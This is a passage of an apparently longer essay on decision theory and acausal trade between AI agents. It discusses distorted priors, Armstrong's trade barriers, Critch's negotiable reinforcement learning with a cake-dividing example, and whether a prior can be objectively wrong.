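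Suppose B does know that A's designer picked the prior to extract concessions. If B just takes the best deal, it gives in, because a gain of 0.6 is better than nothing. But an updateless B can choose its policy by considering how the designer would react. If the designer would use odds of 1/8 only because B gives in to them, refusing them as a policy would lead the designer to use honest odds.

Instead of always refusing, B could follow Yudkowsky's proposal for unfair demands and accept with a probability just low enough to make the distortion unprofitable. A gains 20 with honest odds and 26.5 with distorted ones, so B should accept slightly less than 76% of the time. B loses little by refusing the rest, because the distorted odds leave it little to gain. However, the policy won't change A's prior if A's designer failed to predict it or sincerely believes in odds of 1/8. B therefore needs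 to know why A has its prior as well as what the prior is. If B's designer tries to settle the matter by fixing B's policy first, the result is another commitment race.

Other economic models show that distortion by both sides doesn't always end in deadlock. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider people who let learning programs play a repeated game for them and can give the programs false information. In one example, it costs each of two firms 1/2 to produce a unit, and each earns 1/36 if both report this cost honestly. If one firm tells its program that the cost is 3/8, its program produces more, the rival's program produces less, and the first firm earns 1/32. If both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, 28% less than if both were honest. In another of their games, false reports leave both players better off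 than honest ones would. That can't happen to A and B in the ten-unit example, because honest agents already obtain the largest possible total.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studies negotiators who choose which utility functions to present. This is similar to choosing a prior, because only the product of probability and utility affects the bargain. Even without deceit, negotiations can fail when both sides are so optimistic about what they would get by waiting that no settlement today satisfies both. Yildiz has shown that this failure depends on the bargaining being short. In a long negotiation, sufficiently persistent optimism leads to immediate agreement. Two agents in different possible worlds can't exchange a series of offers, so they can't rely on this result.

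### Barriers to trade

Designers who don't want their agent to trade with merely possible agents could assign those agents' worlds a prior probability of zero. But then no evidence could convince their agent that it was in one of those worlds. In the 2015 post *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong changes the agent's utility function instead.

In his example, two AIs can't interact but know that they reason alike. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either one of its own favourite item or ten of the other's. Because they will make the same choice, both cooperate, and each gets ten of its favourite item instead of one.

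Now suppose that Clippy is switched on by an event X, which is almost certain to happen. Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility, p, with

p′ = p − E(p | not X).

The second term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy had never been switched on. Stapley can't tell whether X happened, so it would have made its ten paperclips anyway. Those ten appear in both terms and cancel out, which makes cooperation worthless to Clippy. A paperclip that Clippy makes itself doesn't cancel, so Clippy prefers to make one. If Stapley has the same kind of barrier, both AIs stop cooperating.

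The barrier would also stop A from dealing with B. B acts on a prediction of A and can't check whether anyone switched A on, so B's help cancels out and A is left with only the loss from its own contribution. For trade, this has the same effect as setting A's odds to zero, but A can still learn which world it is in.

One commenter complained that Armstrong had simply altered the payoffs so that cooperation no longer benefited the agent. He answered that the formula removes whatever the agent would gain from trade, so designers don't need to know who the partners are or what they would offer. According to another comment, the barrier would fail against partners who could check whether the agent existed. It also fails if the agent might be in a simulation, because X would then happen inside the simulation, where its owners could see it and respond. Armstrong later suggested multiplying the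 agent's utility in each world by a measure of how realistic that world is. If the agent can't affect this measure, the result is the same as if the designers had lowered the agent's prior probability of simulations.

Barriers block good deals along with bad ones. With a barrier, Clippy's designer, who wanted paperclips, gets one instead of ten. Armstrong thought it might be possible to block some acausal trades and allow others, which would let designers select their agent's partners. But if barriers became common, agents without them would also suffer from the double decrease.

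### Designers with different priors who share an agent

Two designers may also have to agree on a single agent. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what Pareto optimal policy two parties with different priors should give a machine that will act for both.

Critch proves that the machine then has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also give more priority, as time passes, to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has seen. After the machine observes o, party j's priority is proportional to

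wⱼ × Pⱼ(o),

where wⱼ is the party's initial weight and Pⱼ(o) is the probability it gave to that observation, given what the machine had done. If the parties have the same prior, the priorities never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in a well-known theorem of Harsanyi's. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present the result as a generalisation of that theorem.

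In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. If the robot gives them equal weight at first and then sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets the cake. No robot that keeps its weights fixed can do as well for both of them.

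This is another of Mongin's spurious agreements. Under any single belief about the colour, the two expect a combined 30 from the bet and 40 from sharing the cake. Under Critch's theorem, the machine should therefore make every bet its owners want, wise or not.

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's real beliefs, and leaves open how to get them to report their beliefs honestly. In the cake example, suppose Bob falsely tells the robot that he thinks red and green are equally likely. If the robot sees green, Bob still gets the whole cake. If it sees red, his priority is 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the robot splits the cake. The table shows what Alice and Bob each expect, based on their real beliefs.

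| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50-50 | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, so both lie and end up with an equal split that they consider worse than the honest bet. An impartial observer might prefer the equal split, because the honest bet would have reduced the expected total.

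Critch mentions that the changing priorities can also be interpreted as though the machine were gradually learning a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and whose utility function is right. Critch regards this fact as a fiction, but suggests that a person who weighed several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The rule for shifting priorities doesn't cover trade with possible agents, because it assumes that the machine's action after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another. A predictor like Omega breaks that assumption. Critch acknowledges that very few theorems cover machines that others might copy or simulate. Without a better theory, the two parties could unwittingly give their machine a policy that leaves it open to extortion by predictors.

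### What would make a prior wrong

A's designer took a risk by choosing odds of 1/8, because the deal might have failed. Whether the choice was also a mistake or a kind of cheating depends on what a prior is supposed to represent.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leans towards treating a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. A prior is meant to describe total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information, such as the choice of reference machine. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible prior doesn't solve this problem, because evolution would also have needed a prior if it worked by a process similar to Bayesian updating.

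If a prior measures how much an agent cares about each possible world, A's designer has built an agent that cares about B's world an eighth as much as the designer does. On this view, the designer can't be wrong about how probable B's world is, and manipulating a prior means changing somebody's values or misrepresenting them. B can't correct A's odds by arguing about the facts, because those odds express what A cares about.

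One commenter asked why people wouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives all the weight to worlds where everything goes well. The reply was that people do care about other worlds, and that ignoring them would be like giving every outcome infinite utility. Similarly, changing A's odds doesn't change what A's designer cares about, so the new odds are useful only if they lead to terms that are better when judged by the old odds.

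A prior might instead be a subjective belief that doesn't have to meet any standard outside the agent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that many different priors are equally rational, within limits. Demski's critic adds that an agent has to trust its own prior, which from its point of view is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski replies that this holds only when the agent can specify the alternatives in full. Someone can believe that a better-informed friend has more accurate beliefs, or that their own beliefs will be more accurate next year, without knowing what those beliefs are.

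If priors are subjective in this way, odds of 1/8 are no less correct than even odds, and another designer might sincerely hold them. The objection to A's odds is that nobody believed them until A was built. Whether a prior is manipulative then depends on how the agent got it, and A's designer chose these odds for their effect on others instead of reporting a belief. Neither A nor B can discover this by examining the odds, which look right to A, so B has to find out about A's designer.

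Demski's call for a standard beyond accuracy implies that a prior can be correct or incorrect, as 1/2 is supposed to be correct for Omega's coin. A strict subjectivist has to say that no coin is really fair, because each coin lands one way or the other. Demski calls a toss fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses in which heads comes up about half the time, with no other pattern that a reasoner of limited intelligence could exploit.

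If there is such a standard, A's odds can be mistaken, and manipulating an agent means moving its prior away from the correct prior or hindering its search for that prior. Changing an agent's prior for one's own benefit would then not always be manipulation. The predictor that made the other Alice think of crazy drivers profited from her discovery, but the predictor also corrected her if her prior should have included them all along. But Demski's test for coins has no obvious counterpart for whole worlds. B's world doesn't belong to a sequence of worlds whose frequencies anybody could count, so it is unclear what would make even odds correct and 1/8 incorrect.

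In a comment on *Policy Alignment*, Dai wrote that if prior weights are objective, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones, but if they express how much people care about each world, he might want it to learn them from people. An AI built to look for the correct weights wouldn't necessarily keep the 1/8 it was given, so a designer who wanted the better terms would have to stop it from looking.
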